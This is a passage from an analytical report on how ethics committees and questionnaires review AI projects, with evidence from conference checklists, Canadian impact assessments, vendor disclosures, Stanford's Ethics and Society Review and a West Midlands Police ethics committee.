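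The interviews after the task gave stronger support for questionnaires. Boyd began with general questions about each engineer's plan, and four more people brought up an ethical issue. Boyd then directly asked the eight who still hadn't mentioned one whether they had noticed any ethical or legal problems, and seven named one. They evidently had the knowledge but hadn't thought to use it, or hadn't thought it relevant. The same question on a form would probably have prompted them to name the problem. But Boyd warns that people could start answering "no" out of habit if the question appeared on every form.

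Engineers who noticed an issue also did not always understand it. One mentioned a well-known project on bias in facial recognition almost immediately, but then looked through the photographs and thought they were almost evenly distributed. The sample was 89% white, which a simple count would have revealed. Another planned to fix the shortage of dark-skinned faces by using software to darken the skin in existing photographs. If either had written "we considered demographic bias and took steps to address it" on a form, a lay committee would have had no reason to object.

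The timing may also have helped. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers were more likely than usual to be thinking about race and policing.

A general code of ethics had less effect. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, such as whether to write software that cheats an emissions test. About half of the participants, chosen at random, first read a short version of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. The others read only that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals.

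The code may still have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect. On the dilemma about a responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose one of the two options, against 59% of those who didn't. Participants also described what they would do in an imaginary job, where doing the right thing required no sacrifice.

A real case seemed to matter more than principles. Nineteen students recognized the emissions dilemma as the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them said they would write the cheating software. Other students were significantly more willing to write it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions when they can connect those decisions to notorious cases. This is plausible, but students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

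### Tools that list harms for the developer

Newer tools are designed to suggest answers as well as ask questions. *Farsight* (2024) describes one for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. While they work, it shows them news reports about related AI failures and a machine-generated list of possible uses of the application, the people each use would affect and how it could harm them. Users can add, edit or delete items on the list.

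The experiment involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers and most of the rest product managers, linguists and AI researchers. On average they rated their experience with responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5, so they were not ethics specialists. Each participant first listed the possible harms of an email summarizer without help, then used one of three assigned aids on a different application, then listed the harms of an article summarizer without help. The three aids were Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight, and a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions for anticipating harm with a list of 20 harm categories. Seven researchers experienced in such evaluations rated how likely and how severe each harm was.

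People who had used Farsight became better at identifying harms without it. Measuring that improvement is a more demanding test than asking whether they liked the tool, and the written guide was a fair comparison because it resembles what companies already use. But participants did the second unaided task in the same 60- or 90-minute session, so the improvement may not last. Experts rated how serious each harm sounded, but nobody could check whether it would occur, because the applications were only descriptions.

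*RiskRAG* (2025) drafts a risk report from a description of a model. It finds the model cards of similar models and related entries in the AI Incident Database, and a language model turns them into a list of risks with suggested remedies. To test it, its developers hid the risk sections of some of the most downloaded model cards on Hugging Face and checked how much of them the tool could reconstruct.

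When the tool drew on the ten most similar cards, its best settings recovered about 75% of the risks that the original developers had written down, but only about 21% of its suggestions matched anything in the original card. Drawing on 15 cards raised the recovery rate to at most 78% and lowered the match rate to 16% or less. The tool's developers examined the ten most downloaded models by hand and judged most of the suggestions relevant, including some that the original cards had left out, so the low match rate partly reflects how little the cards contained.

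Even so, a committee that received such a report would have a long list of plausible risks but no indication of which ones the system actually has, so someone would still have to run the tests.

In a preliminary study of men in technical jobs in the United States, 74% of participants preferred RiskRAG's report to an ordinary model card. In a later study, which included designers and media professionals, the reports led people to choose between AI models more carefully. That task is closer to what a committee does, but choosing the better of two models is easier than deciding whether to approve one.

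### The surgical checklist

People who favor checklists for AI often point to surgery, where the evidence is much better. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, as they introduced a 19-item checklist. Surgical teams used it to confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and a count of sponges and instruments, among other things. Deaths fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8% of the 3,955 studied after it, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

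These gains are large for a one-page checklist. But the study had no comparison hospitals, so some of the gains could have come from other changes during those months, including staff knowing that researchers were watching them.

The measured effect was much smaller when a whole health system adopted checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the first study.

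One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with and had less to gain. Another is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety research, took the second view in an editorial published with the study. The hospitals themselves had reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but their reports would look the same whether a team had stopped to count the sponges or had filled in the sheet afterwards.

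An ethics committee has further reasons not to expect gains like those in the first study. Every item on the surgical list is a step that surgeons already know is worthwhile but sometimes forget. The people who read the list can carry out the step at once, and others in the room can see whether they have, for example by checking that every sponge is in the tray.

A committee reading a form about an AI system is looking for flaws that perhaps nobody has found yet. The evidence is in data its members can't see, and the person who filled in the form did so weeks earlier in another building.

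A request to report accuracy by group is closer to an item on a surgical checklist, because it names a definite step. A form made of such items could plausibly prevent known failures. It would do little to prevent kinds of failure its writers had never seen, and a new kind of AI system is likely to have some.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have given real ethics committees AI projects with known flaws and counted how many of the flaws they caught, which would be the most direct test of review by questionnaire. The experiments above provide only indirect evidence, because those on review boards involved drugs, devices and baby care, while those on AI tested engineers, students and others who were not serving on a committee.

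Using existing methods, researchers could prepare several versions of a realistic application for a tumour detector. One would give only the 92%, another would bury the 65% in technical language, and another would state it in a plain table. A clean version, with equal accuracy in every group, would show how often committees raise false alarms. If a body like the HRA cooperated, researchers could send each committee a random version without revealing that it was a test, much as in the neonatal study.

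The main obstacle is the small number of committees. To reliably distinguish a catch rate of 30% from one of 60%, researchers would need about 42 reviews of each version, or 84 to compare two versions. England had 67 committees when Trace and Kolstoe wrote, and fewer than a third of those the HRA approached for the neonatal study agreed to take part. Researchers would therefore have to ask each volunteer committee to review several planted projects, or recruit committees in more than one country.

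## What developers write on the forms

Forms completed by developers are easier to study than planted flaws, if researchers can get them. IRB applications are usually confidential, so researchers have mostly read other forms. One language-technology conference has published its authors' checklists, the Canadian government publishes risk questionnaires from its departments, and vendors give hospitals documents describing their models. These forms are rarely written for ethics committees, but the people who fill them in do similar work to IRB applicants and answer similar questions.

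### Checklists from a language-technology conference

The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) requires authors to complete a checklist on responsible research. The organizers released the checklists of papers accepted for the 2025 meeting. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the checklists for 3,214 papers, each with 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 responses. Of these papers, 1,809 were in the main track and 1,405 were in Findings, a second tier for work that reviewers consider narrower or less thoroughly tested.

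Five of the questions are general, such as whether the authors ran computational experiments, and each introduces a group of more detailed ones. Authors answer yes, no or "not applicable". On a detailed question, they have to cite the relevant section of the paper if they answer yes and explain why if they answer no, but they don't have to explain "not applicable".

In the main track, 53% of authors dismissed the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Jinnath and Zhao count only 223 "no" answers, about 12% of main-track papers, so most of the 53% seem to have ticked "not applicable", the only answer that didn't require them to write anything.

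Jinnath and Zhao are too strict in thinking that no author should have dismissed the question. A study of medieval Latin grammar, for example, may have no risk worth a paragraph. But this is unlikely to be true of half the papers at a conference where so much of the work is about language models.

Jinnath and Zhao also examined 2,074 cases in which main-track authors had to explain a "no" answer. They classed explanations of more than ten words as adequate, those of one to ten words as brief, and blanks as empty. By this measure, 44.9% were inadequate. Most of those were brief, and 213 were blank. The risk question had the highest share of blanks, at 17.1%, or about 38 papers. Authors who answered "no" to a question about reporting their use of AI assistants left only 3.1% of the explanations blank.

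Word count is a weak measure of quality, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. One of their sample explanations, from a paper that didn't discuss licensing, is that the authors used the material under its original license. It is reasonably informative, but at eight words it would count as inadequate. An author could also write 40 words about risk without naming a specific risk. The 44.9% therefore measures effort better than content, although blank answers are inadequate by any standard.

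Some authors also contradicted themselves, answering "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a detailed one that depended on it. For example, some said they had used no datasets, code or models, then said they had documented them. The paper's abstract puts the rate of such contradictions at 6% of all checklists, but the body reports 15.5% of main-track papers (281) and 18.1% of Findings papers. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figures are more credible because the main-track one comes with a count and a breakdown by question group.

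These errors probably don't come from the way Jinnath and Zhao extracted the data. They used a language model to read the tick boxes, then compared 2,911 items from 71 checklists with the originals by hand and found three mistakes.

Less is known about the "yes" answers, which made up 57.8% of main-track responses. Jinnath and Zhao counted how often authors cited the same sections of their papers. In the worst case, a checklist had more than 40 citations to fewer than five sections. One long methods section can answer several questions, so repetition isn't always a fault. A more serious problem is that some authors who claimed to have discussed risks cited a "Limitations" section that covered only technical shortcomings. The share of papers that discussed risks is therefore probably below 47%, but Jinnath and Zhao did not measure how often this happened.

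The sample contains only accepted papers, which may make the forms look better than they usually are. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, had access to rejected papers too. They analyzed 10,405 submissions to four conferences that used an earlier checklist in 2020 and 2021, about whether others could repeat the work. Of these submissions, 848, or 8.2%, had the same answer to every question. That answer was yes in 664 cases and no in only one. Another 89 checklists were blank, all at the one conference that allowed blanks.

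Submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "yes" answers were accepted less often than average at all four conferences. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors ticked "yes" just to get through the form. They take the lower acceptance rate as a sign that reviewers judged the paper rather than the checklist. A hospital committee often can't judge the AI system itself, because the form may be most of the information it has.

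### Canada's scored questionnaire

A careless answer on a conference checklist has few consequences, but federal departments' answers on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment determine how much scrutiny an AI system receives. Departments must complete this online questionnaire for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). It covers the system's design, algorithm, data and impact, and the type of decision.

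Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Each answer earns points, weighted by how much risk it adds or removes. The risk questions produce a raw impact score. A separate mitigation score covers safeguards, such as audit trails, privacy protection and a way for people to challenge a decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The result, as a share of the maximum, determines the impact level:

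| Share of maximum score | Impact level |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | 1 |
| 26–50% | 2 |
| 51–75% | 3 |
| 76–100% | 4 |

As an invented example, suppose the maximum score is 200 and a project's raw score is 104, which is 52%, or Level 3. With enough mitigation points, the score falls to 88.4, or 44%, and the project drops to Level 2. Duties such as peer review apply only from Level 2 upwards, so a department's description of its own safeguards can reduce outside scrutiny of them.

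One published example is the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in employment insurance. The system looks for cases in which recalculating a claim would change nothing, so that officers can spend their time on other cases. Its raw score was 30. Its mitigation score of 29 earned no deduction, so its final score was also 30. This placed it in Level 1, which requires neither peer review nor notice to the people affected.

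The completed form does contain useful information, such as that officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. But this safeguard only works if clients know they have a reason to ask, and at Level 1 the department has no duty to tell them about the system. A reader with no technical training could notice that gap if someone put the two answers side by side.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) is more critical of a different Canadian assessment, for a tool that reads employee reviews. It finds little discussion in the assessment of why the tool might cause harm. The form opened with yes-or-no questions that left no room to elaborate, including whether the stakes of the decision were very high. It covered training data only by general type. The question about stakes is poorly suited to self-reporting because the department that wants the system decides what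 "very high" means. The scoring gives departments a reason to answer such questions dishonestly to get a lower level, though no evidence shows that they do.

According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, the Treasury Board team that runs the assessment calls it a work in progress and has revised its questions and scoring several times. Such revisions can improve the form without establishing whether departments' answers are true.

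Canada also publishes a simpler form, the AI Register, which first appeared in November 2025. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries, from 42 federal bodies. Departments usually named the technology and the efficiency they hoped to gain. They said much less about how staff learn to use a system or recognize its failures. For some systems that classify or summarize documents, they mentioned no risks, limitations or possible errors.

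The register's design partly explains this. It has fields for a system's capabilities, data sources, users and results, but none for its risks, so a department could complete every field without mentioning a risk. Although the register has a field for data sources, departments did not specify their data practices in 24.4% of entries, and many of the rest offered only phrases such as "internal documents". Das and colleagues studied what departments disclosed, not how the systems performed, so a system with an uninformative entry may still work well.

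### What vendors tell hospitals

A hospital that buys a predictive model relies on the vendor's description of it. In *Assessment of adherence to reporting guidelines by commonly used clinical prediction models*, Lu, Callahan and Patel (2022) examined the documents that Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, provides for its most commonly used models. They combined 15 published guidelines on what such documents should contain into one list of more than 200 items, merging requests that overlapped. Four reviewers checked each document against this list, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

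The documents generally included the items that guidelines request most often, but they frequently left out items on reliability and fairness, including how the model performed for patients of different races, ethnicities or sexes. Those figures would show whether a model described as "92% accurate" is only 65% accurate for some patients.

A low total would not prove much, because no vendor could reasonably be expected to report 200 items and many of them appear in only a few guidelines. But subgroup performance is not an obscure request. The study covered one vendor and checked whether information was present, not whether it was correct. Epic improved its documents in response to the researchers' feedback.

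US regulators later made much of this disclosure compulsory. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health software have had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it, such as a sepsis alert. The facts include who paid for the tool, its intended population, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on the rule. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that the required information included validation benchmarks for demographic groups.

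This duty ends on December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification program, removed it in a final rule published on October 28. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools, which according to Pennic included monitoring for drift. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC dropped much of its December 2025 proposal but kept the removal of the disclosure requirement.

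ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that complying discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. The first point is probably true, since clinicians have little time during a shift to read about training data. But most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams are the ones who read the disclosures. This objection is stronger than ONC's argument, because a committee needs the information once, before it approves a tool, however often clinicians look at it afterwards. Nonalgorithmic also points out that many of the tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

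Hospitals can still get the information by demanding it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital system may be able to do this, but a small one has less bargaining power, and its committee may not know what to ask for once there is no federal list.

### Which questions get useful answers

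Across these forms, developers give the most information about how they built a system. In the EMNLP checklists, authors answered "yes" most often to questions about limitations, datasets, code and experiments, and less often to those about risks and human participants. The figure for human participants is low mostly because many language-technology papers involve none.

Researchers wrote readily about their method's limitations but much less about its risks to people. This difference is harder to excuse, because both questions apply to every paper. Developers' model cards on Hugging Face have the same weakness, with plenty about the model's faults and little about misuse.

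Developers also leave out some technical information. Magnusson and colleagues found that authors reported a clear description of the model for 96.3% of submissions, but a link to the code for only 45.9% and the running time of their programs for fewer than half. Most authors could have supplied these details, but doing so takes extra work and gives other people something to check. The conference authors usually reported basic statistics about their data, while many Canadian departments described their data sources only as "internal documents".

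Developers tend to give good answers when the information already exists and can't easily be used against them. Information about harm often meets neither condition, because someone has to work out who could be hurt and then measure the harm, and the result may delay the project.

The wording of "Did you discuss any potential risks?" makes things worse, because the question is about the paper and an author can truthfully answer "yes" after writing one vague sentence. Asking for accuracy by group avoids this for one kind of harm. A committee would still need an open question about misuse or about staff relying too much on the tool, and should expect weak answers.

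### Publication, penalties and evidence

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing conference checklists to make authors more accountable. EMNLP published them in 2025, and although authors apparently knew in advance that it would, many left explanations blank and contradicted themselves. Publication is not enough to produce careful answers, but it may have helped. Nobody has compared published and unpublished versions of the same checklist.

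Publishing the forms also lets people with a stake in the system read them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who uses published impact assessments to find out how algorithms affect decisions about his clients. A lawyer defending a client has a stronger motive to read closely than a conference reviewer with many papers to review. Most hospital committees keep their forms private, so readers with this motive can't see them.

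There is less evidence about penalties. The contradictory EMNLP checklists all belonged to accepted papers, so the contradictions evidently did not prevent acceptance. The end of the US disclosure rule could provide more evidence. Hospitals could keep their vendors' current documents, grade them by Lu and colleagues' method, and then grade the versions that vendors supply after December 28. If the fairness sections shrink, the legal duty was probably improving disclosure.

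Jinnath and Zhao recommend having software block contradictory answers and reject blank explanations, and both changes would take little work. They also suggest a minimum word count, which is less promising. A developer who now writes "no risks" could meet it by saying the same thing at greater length, and a lay committee might find the longer version more convincing.

Requiring evidence has better support. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, a large machine-learning conference, where 38.8% of submissions stated that their code was available. When at least one reviewer checked, the figure fell to 27.7%, so more than a quarter of the claims did not hold up at that point. Many of these authors were probably not lying. Some authors who filled in the language-technology checklists answered "yes" because they planned to release their code later, and 74.4% of the final NeurIPS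 papers did link to code. But when a committee makes its decision, it needs to know whether something already exists or is only planned.

A reviewer needs no special skill to check a link. A hospital committee could make its own form almost as easy to check by requiring developers to attach a table of results by group. Any member could see whether the table is there, though confirming the numbers would still take independent testing.

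## What committees found when they reviewed AI projects

Few committees publish their assessments of the forms they receive. The fullest accounts of AI review come from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), Stanford University, WHO and a police force in England. People who designed or ran the reviews wrote all of these accounts except WHO's, so they knew the cases well but had a reason to present them favorably.

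### The Veterans Affairs pilot

Makridis and colleagues tried out their eight questions at VA sites in Washington, Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. They describe only one project in detail, a lung cancer study in which a company wanted to compare its blood test for circulating tumour cells with the usual biopsy. Both the company and the project had "AI" in their names. The study plan didn't make clear how the company had developed the test, or whether it would use patients' scans to build a new product with machine learning.

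The board assumed that the study involved AI and asked the company the questions. After several rounds of correspondence, it learned that the company had no AI product or technology. The company withdrew the study from that site and tried another, which had a more detailed intake process based on the questions. The study eventually closed there too.

Makridis and colleagues conclude from this case that the questions are effective in preventing risks from inadequate use of AI. The case is an odd example of this, because the study didn't involve AI. The board was useful in refusing to approve a vague plan and in asking what would happen to patients' scans, which is a fair question about any technology. But the first of the eight questions asks whether the project develops an AI tool, and the board still needed several rounds to get an answer.

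The remaining evidence is mostly favorable comments. Most AI studies reviewed with the questions caused no dispute, and no investigator objected to answering them. The Kansas City board received seven AI studies and used the questions to review four. A neurologist on that board said its reviewers hadn't previously looked at projects from an AI perspective and the questions helped them ask the right things.

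His comment carries some weight because he had reviewed projects both ways. But it is about what reviewers paid attention to, and Makridis and colleagues don't describe any AI risk that the questions revealed or any AI system that a team changed as a result. They also report that the questions speed up review but give no review times.

There was also no comparison group. The three Kansas City studies reviewed without the questions could have served as a small one, but the paper doesn't report what the board asked about them. Three studies against four would be far too few for a statistical test, but readers could have seen whether the board raised different issues when it had the questions.

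### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 for research that poses risks to society rather than to its participants, which an IRB would not normally review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe how the ESR worked in its first year.

Researchers who apply for a grant from the university's AI institute have to attach a statement, usually of a page or more. They first describe the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, then set out principles for limiting those risks and explain how the project's design follows them. The institute chooses which proposals it wants to fund based on merit. At least two members of a faculty panel, one from a related field and one from a different field, then read each of those proposals. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, which the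 researchers receive without the reviewers' names.

The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It clears some proposals immediately and asks other teams to respond, sometimes more than once. The institute doesn't release the money until this process is over. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but the institute makes the final decision.

The three parts depend on each other. The statement makes researchers think about risks while they can still change the design, the panel gives them a reason to write it carefully, and the withheld money ensures that they answer the panel's questions. The organizers added the requirement to describe remedies after seeing early statements in which researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

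The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large teams and ten of the small ones to respond, and in the end it supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues then compared the risks that researchers had described in the 35 small proposals with the new ones that the panel raised. The most common were:

| Issue | Projects where researchers raised it | Projects where the panel added it |
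|---|---|---|
| Who is represented in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel raised at least one new issue on 26 of the 35 projects, including 18 of the 25 that it cleared without asking for a response. This is good evidence that reviewers think of risks that developers leave off a form. Harm to particular groups was the only common issue that the panel added more often than researchers mentioned it. Researchers often discussed who was in their data, but less often discussed who the finished system might harm.

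The counts don't show that the added risks were real or serious. The panel asked one team how it would share its findings on sea level with nearby Indigenous communities. The researchers replied that sea level didn't change more for communities close to an ice sheet, and the panel dropped the point. Another researcher complained that the panel had listed concerns without saying how much each one mattered. The panel proposed specific remedies on only six of the 35 projects.

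Stanford's panel drew its members from computer science, engineering and medicine as well as philosophy, history, anthropology and other fields. When a team proposed an AI tutor, the panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those who were easiest to engage and neglect those who were likely to drop out, many of them from poorer families. Spotting this takes some knowledge of both how such systems learn and who leaves school early. The Stanford results are therefore weak evidence of what a committee without technical members would notice.

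### What the Stanford researchers changed

Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports on its own web page that all the researchers surveyed after its first year were willing to submit to the review again (95% interval 87–100%), and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project (37–77%). These intervals correspond to about 26 answers, 15 of which reported an influence.

The intervals reflect only chance, not who chose to reply. Researchers on 12 of the 35 small projects didn't answer. If one person from each had replied that the review made no difference, the 58% would fall to about 39%. All the respondents were willing to submit again, but partly out of resignation. Among researchers whose proposals the panel had cleared without a response, 37% would submit again only if they had to.

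The interviews give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change to their project, and one of these had rebuilt the main research question around privacy. Six expected the review to affect later work, and five reported no change. The remaining researcher said the panel's advice might have helped, but the team had already collected its data.

One engineer described a team that spent two hours thinking of harmful uses for its technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. This directly supports the idea that a form can do good before anyone reads it, and suggests that part of the effect comes from expecting a knowledgeable reader. However, some researchers had applied for the grant partly because of the review, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand.

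The panel also mostly obtained promises from researchers. One team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. The team agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project. Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for researchers to report on such commitments in their annual grant reports, but had no results yet.

Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants, described five years of the program in a letter to the US National Science Foundation. By then the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Privacy came up in 45%, errors by the tool in 34%, leaving affected communities out of the design in 26% and errors by users in 23%. These figures don't separate the risks that researchers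 identified from those the panel added, so they are less useful for judging the panel than the first-year table.

The letter's most persuasive case is a program for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic. An example in the statement's instructions led the researchers to realize that someone could use the program to design poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel asked them to do more, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists. They decided that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

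The wording of the form mattered here, as it did for Boyd's engineers, who named a problem only when asked about it directly. In the first year, an engineer complained that the original instructions amounted to asking "what do you think is wrong?", so the organizers added common issues and sample remedies. The letter includes no count of proposals that the panel opposed and no figures on whether teams kept their promises. Its signatories, several of whom run the program, recommended that the foundation adopt something similar.

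### What a committee asked, and what it could have asked

WHO describes a study that a research ethics committee reviewed, then lists further issues the committee could have discussed. The researchers wanted to find out whether a person's voice contains early signs of depression. They planned to record 25 patients aged 13 to 18 at a psychiatric clinic, and a company would use machine learning to search the recordings for patterns.

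| What the committee raised | What WHO adds |
|---|---|
| What the study would produce, and who would own the tool | What evidence supported the hypothesis and the study's scientific validity |
| What would happen to the recordings, and who could use them for how long | How the researchers would protect consent among teenagers in psychiatric treatment |
| Whether the algorithm would retain data that could identify participants | Whether the teenagers understood how the tool worked and its risks |
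| The terms of the collaboration, and any limits on the company's use of the results | Whether the sample was large enough and the results would apply to other people |

The committee concentrated on data, ownership and contracts, and reviewed them well. Its question about what the algorithm would retain was technically astute, because the researchers planned to anonymize the recordings and WHO notes elsewhere that nobody can truly de-identify a voice sample. The main questions it left out were whether the tool would work and whether the teenagers could properly agree to take part.

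Most of these omissions had little to do with a lack of AI training. Consent from young psychiatric patients is a familiar subject for any research ethics committee, and a lay member can ask whether 25 people are enough. If the tool classified 20 of the 25 correctly, its measured accuracy would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 93%. Its true accuracy could be little better than a coin toss or high enough to be useful.

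WHO's additions are also incomplete, because neither list covers a problem with the choice of participants. All 25 had a diagnosis, and WHO mentions no comparison group of healthy teenagers in its summary. A model trained on these recordings might learn to distinguish one disorder from another, but it couldn't learn how depressed teenagers sound different from healthy ones, which a screening tool would need to detect.

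Not everything in the second column should count as a failure. Specialists with time to write about a case will nearly always think of more questions than a committee with a full agenda, and this committee may have left scientific validity to another body. WHO doesn't report how the researchers answered, what the committee decided or whether any harm followed.

In another of its cases, from New Zealand, a problem did emerge later. With approval from a university's research ethics committee, a researcher obtained chest X-rays from a public health service, then removed identifying details and shared the collection with scientists around the world. One of the projects that used it found that separate X-rays of the same person could be linked, so anyone with a named X-ray might be able to identify that patient in the collection. The hosting platforms were asked to remove the data.

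WHO doesn't say whether the committee had considered this risk. If nobody had yet shown that the X-rays could be linked, a researcher could have written "the images are anonymous" on a form in good faith and been wrong. Only testing, or requiring the researcher to report new findings about re-identification, would have helped.

### A police committee in England

West Midlands Police has a data laboratory that builds predictive tools. In 2019 the elected commissioner who oversees the force set up a committee to advise on them. The chief constable decides whether to use a tool, and the committee cannot stop one. Although the committee is outside research, it is a useful comparison because it has published most of its papers, so readers can follow a project for several years.

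*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is based on the minutes of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee and interviews with 26 people. Oswald chairs the committee. Its members include lay people, police representatives and academics in subjects such as law, philosophy and computer science. In July 2020 it was also interviewing for a data analytics specialist, according to its minutes (West Midlands Police Ethics Committee, 2020).

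The committee's advice changed a tool that estimates which offenders will commit more harmful crimes. Members were concerned about data from searches in which officers had stopped someone and found nothing, because such data partly reflect whom officers choose to stop. The laboratory removed these records, and a police interviewee said that accuracy didn't suffer. Members also asked whether the remaining data could reveal ethnicity indirectly. The laboratory hadn't considered this until then, so it ran a test and found that they could not.

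Interviewees did not always remember the committee's influence reliably. One member recalled that the committee had persuaded the laboratory to exclude data on suspects whom the police had not charged. The minutes and briefing papers suggest that the original model did not include suspects who weren't also offenders. The 58% of Stanford researchers who reported an influence also relied on memory, and nobody checked their answers against project documents.

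#### The coding error

The committee's best-known case came from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a Home Office-funded project involving several police forces. In its briefing to the committee, NDAS (2019) proposed a tool that would predict who would commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife, and give a risk score to everyone known to the police.

The developers believed that 54 of every 100 people the tool classed as high risk in the West Midlands would go on to commit such an offence, and 74 of every 100 in West Yorkshire. The committee repeatedly objected that 54 was too few. Members needed no technical training to see that the other 46 might face police attention over a crime they were never going to commit.

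But the 54 was wrong. In July 2020 the National Data Analytics Solution (2020), which developed the tool, told the committee that a flaw in the code had made the figures unreliable and that the true ones were significantly lower. Neither NDAS in its submission nor Oswald and colleagues in their study credit the committee with finding the error. NDAS reworked the tool but later shelved the project, partly because of the committee's doubts.

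The committee recognized the risk that police would act on weak predictions, but missed the coding error that made the predictions look better than they were. If the flawed code had produced a figure of 95 instead of 54, the same members might not have objected. Their technical knowledge helped them interpret the figures in a briefing paper, but only someone who examined the code or repeated the analysis could have found the error.

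The new figures for the reworked tool came from historical data on 65 people whom an existing police method had picked out. Within two years, 24 of them (37%) committed serious violence. The tool flagged 29 of the 65, and 13 of those (45%) committed serious violence, compared with 11 of the 36 (31%) it didn't flag. With so few people, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, and NDAS itself called the results preliminary.

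#### A tool that was 92% accurate

The laboratory evaluated the offender tool's results from September 2021 to April 2022 and found that it was 92% accurate overall, but that its precision, the share of flagged people who did what the tool predicted, had fallen to 38%. Oswald and colleagues found no sign in the minutes that the committee commented on this drop.

The published figures imply that about 54 of every 1,000 offenders went on to high-harm crime. The tool flagged 41 of them, missed 13, and wrongly flagged another 66 people. Most of its 92% accuracy came from the 880 people it correctly left alone. That accuracy had hardly changed since the first tests, so a committee member who looked only at that number would have had no reason to worry.

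The minutes aren't a word-for-word record, so somebody may have raised the problem. The laboratory had noticed it anyway, and an early version of a rebuilt model had much better precision. Still, the committee that saw these figures included several academics, and a hospital board with fewer specialists could just as easily overlook them.

When it reviewed a tool for detecting modern slavery, the committee had already asked NDAS to state how many people the tool would flag in a given population, how many of them it would flag wrongly, and how many cases it would miss. In that format, the offender tool's results would have included the line "107 people flagged, 66 of them wrongly", which a lay member could hardly overlook. Hospitals could copy this format into their own questionnaires with little effort.

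NDAS agreed to show these numbers on the slavery tool's home page. The committee had also recommended setting up an advisory group of charities and other experts as a priority. NDAS replied that it had briefed the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner and would seek feedback from local anti-slavery networks, which was less than the committee had asked for.

It is hard to find out how often this happened, because no public document systematically records whether the police followed the committee's advice on each project. Interviewees were also concerned that the committee didn't see tools again once officers were using them. One police interviewee complained instead that finished tools went unused while staff waited for permission that the committee had no authority to give.

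### Estimating what everyone missed

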